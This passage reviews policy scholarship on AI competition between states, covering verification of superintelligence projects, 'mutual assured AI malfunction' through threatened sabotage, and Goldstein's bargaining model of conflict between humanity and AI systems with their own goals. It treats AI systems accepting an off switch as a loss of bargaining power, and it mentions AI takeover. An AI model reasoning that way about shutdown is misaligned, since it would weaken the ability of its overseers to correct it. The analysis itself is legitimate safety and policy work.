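Katzke and Futerman don't expect commitments like an escrow to help, because no realistic penalty can outweigh a state's survival. They rely on verification, which shows each state what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections often fail because they expose too much. This would be a serious problem for AI in general, because armies and civilians use it in similar ways. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects are different, since each would need enormous data centres that satellites could spot, and states could keep these separate from their military computers. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread the work over many sites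 or do it with much less computing power.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, trust agreements less. They think armed forces want the abilities that a treaty would ban, and that someone would break the treaty unless others could threaten force. They would rather states kept the power to sabotage any project that seems likely to give its owner dominance, by blackmailing insiders, hacking its cooling systems or, in an extreme case, bombing it. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. It would work only if data centres stayed vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other's missiles by agreeing in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

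This balance would protect rivals without requiring them to trust anyone's intentions. But the less a rival would lose by attacking, the less suspicion it would need to justify an attack. In the earlier example, if the rival lost 2 instead of 20 by stopping an American project, it would act whenever it saw more than a 2 percent chance of being trampled. It might then attack data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections too, and expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day report whether a site follows the rules and reveal nothing else, which would remove much of the danger that Coe and Vaynman described.

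### When the rising power is an AI system

In all these proposals, the dominant party is a state. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* instead applies Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with their own goals. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools. If this assumption made people certain of victory, they might reject any deal the AI systems would accept.

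Better tests of what AI systems can do would help correct such mistakes. But AI systems would still keep getting stronger, possibly in sudden jumps, so people could not rely on any bargain they made today. Some bargains would also shift the balance of power themselves, as ceding the islands Stalin demanded from Finland would have done. AI systems would be weaker in every later dispute if they accepted an off switch, as would people if they let AI systems improve themselves.

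Goldstein therefore proposes measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He restricts his argument to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. Far stronger systems would no more need to bargain with people than people need to bargain with ants. Humanity would then depend on a master's goodwill, as Sparrow feared.
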